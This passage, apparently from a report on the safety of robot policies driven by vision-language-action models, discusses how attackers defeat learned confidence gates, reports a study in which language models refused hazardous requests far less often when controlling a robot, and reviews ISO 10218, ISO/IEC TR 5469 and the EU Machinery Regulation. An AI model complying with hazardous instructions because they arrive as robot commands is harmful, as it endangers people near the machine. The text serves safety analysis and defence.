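Statistical guarantees do not solve the problem of hostile inputs. A conformal threshold limits errors on average when new cases resemble the calibration cases, but an attacker looks for cases where the gate fails. A gate that misses 1% of dangerous actions in ordinary use could miss nearly all of those an attacker selects.

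An attack can also be a simple harmful request, such as the hazardous instructions that π0 followed in *HazardArena*. General-purpose language models often refuse such requests in conversation, but *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that they refuse much less often when they control a robot. Refusal rates were 73% and 84% for two ways of wording the requests in text, and between 18% and 25% for four methods of robot control. On a physical robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials. These models were not VLAs, but the result shows that a refusal learned in text may not carry over to movement.

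Independent information is a better defence. An attacker can't change a laser scanner's clearance measurement by rewording an instruction, or a list of authorised users by altering the camera image. They might still interfere with the scanner or the list directly, but they would have to defeat that check as well as the policy.

### Safety standards and the EU Machinery Regulation

Industrial safety rules separate a machine's ordinary control from its safety functions, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit near people. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, last revised in 2025, requires safety functions to reach set levels of reliability. A common one, performance level d, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average.

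That figure covers random hardware faults, while other rules govern how engineers specify, write and test software. It is still a useful comparison for a learned gate. By the rule of three, showing through testing alone that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours would take about three million hours without one, or more than 340 years on one robot. The studies of VLA confidence typically use hundreds or thousands of short episodes.

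Guidance on neural networks in safety functions is less settled. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, discusses them but sets no binding requirements. One arrangement it describes uses a conventional safety function to protect a machine controlled by AI. In a robot with a VLA, for example, the policy could choose the movements while a separate, tested circuit limits speed and force.

The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from 20 January 2027, specifically covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", as well as machines with such systems built in. Manufacturers must involve an approved independent body in assessing these safety systems. It is less clear how "self-evolving" applies to a network whose weights are fixed after training.

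The regulation also requires that control systems with self-evolving behaviour or varying levels of autonomy keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at any time. For software that performs safety functions, the manufacturer must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.

Under these rules, a confidence gate is probably not a safety function if it only reduces the number of dropped cups and conventional equipment protects people. If someone could be injured when the gate wrongly lets the robot move, the manufacturer has to treat it as a safety function, and a good AUROC on LIBERO would be far from sufficient evidence.
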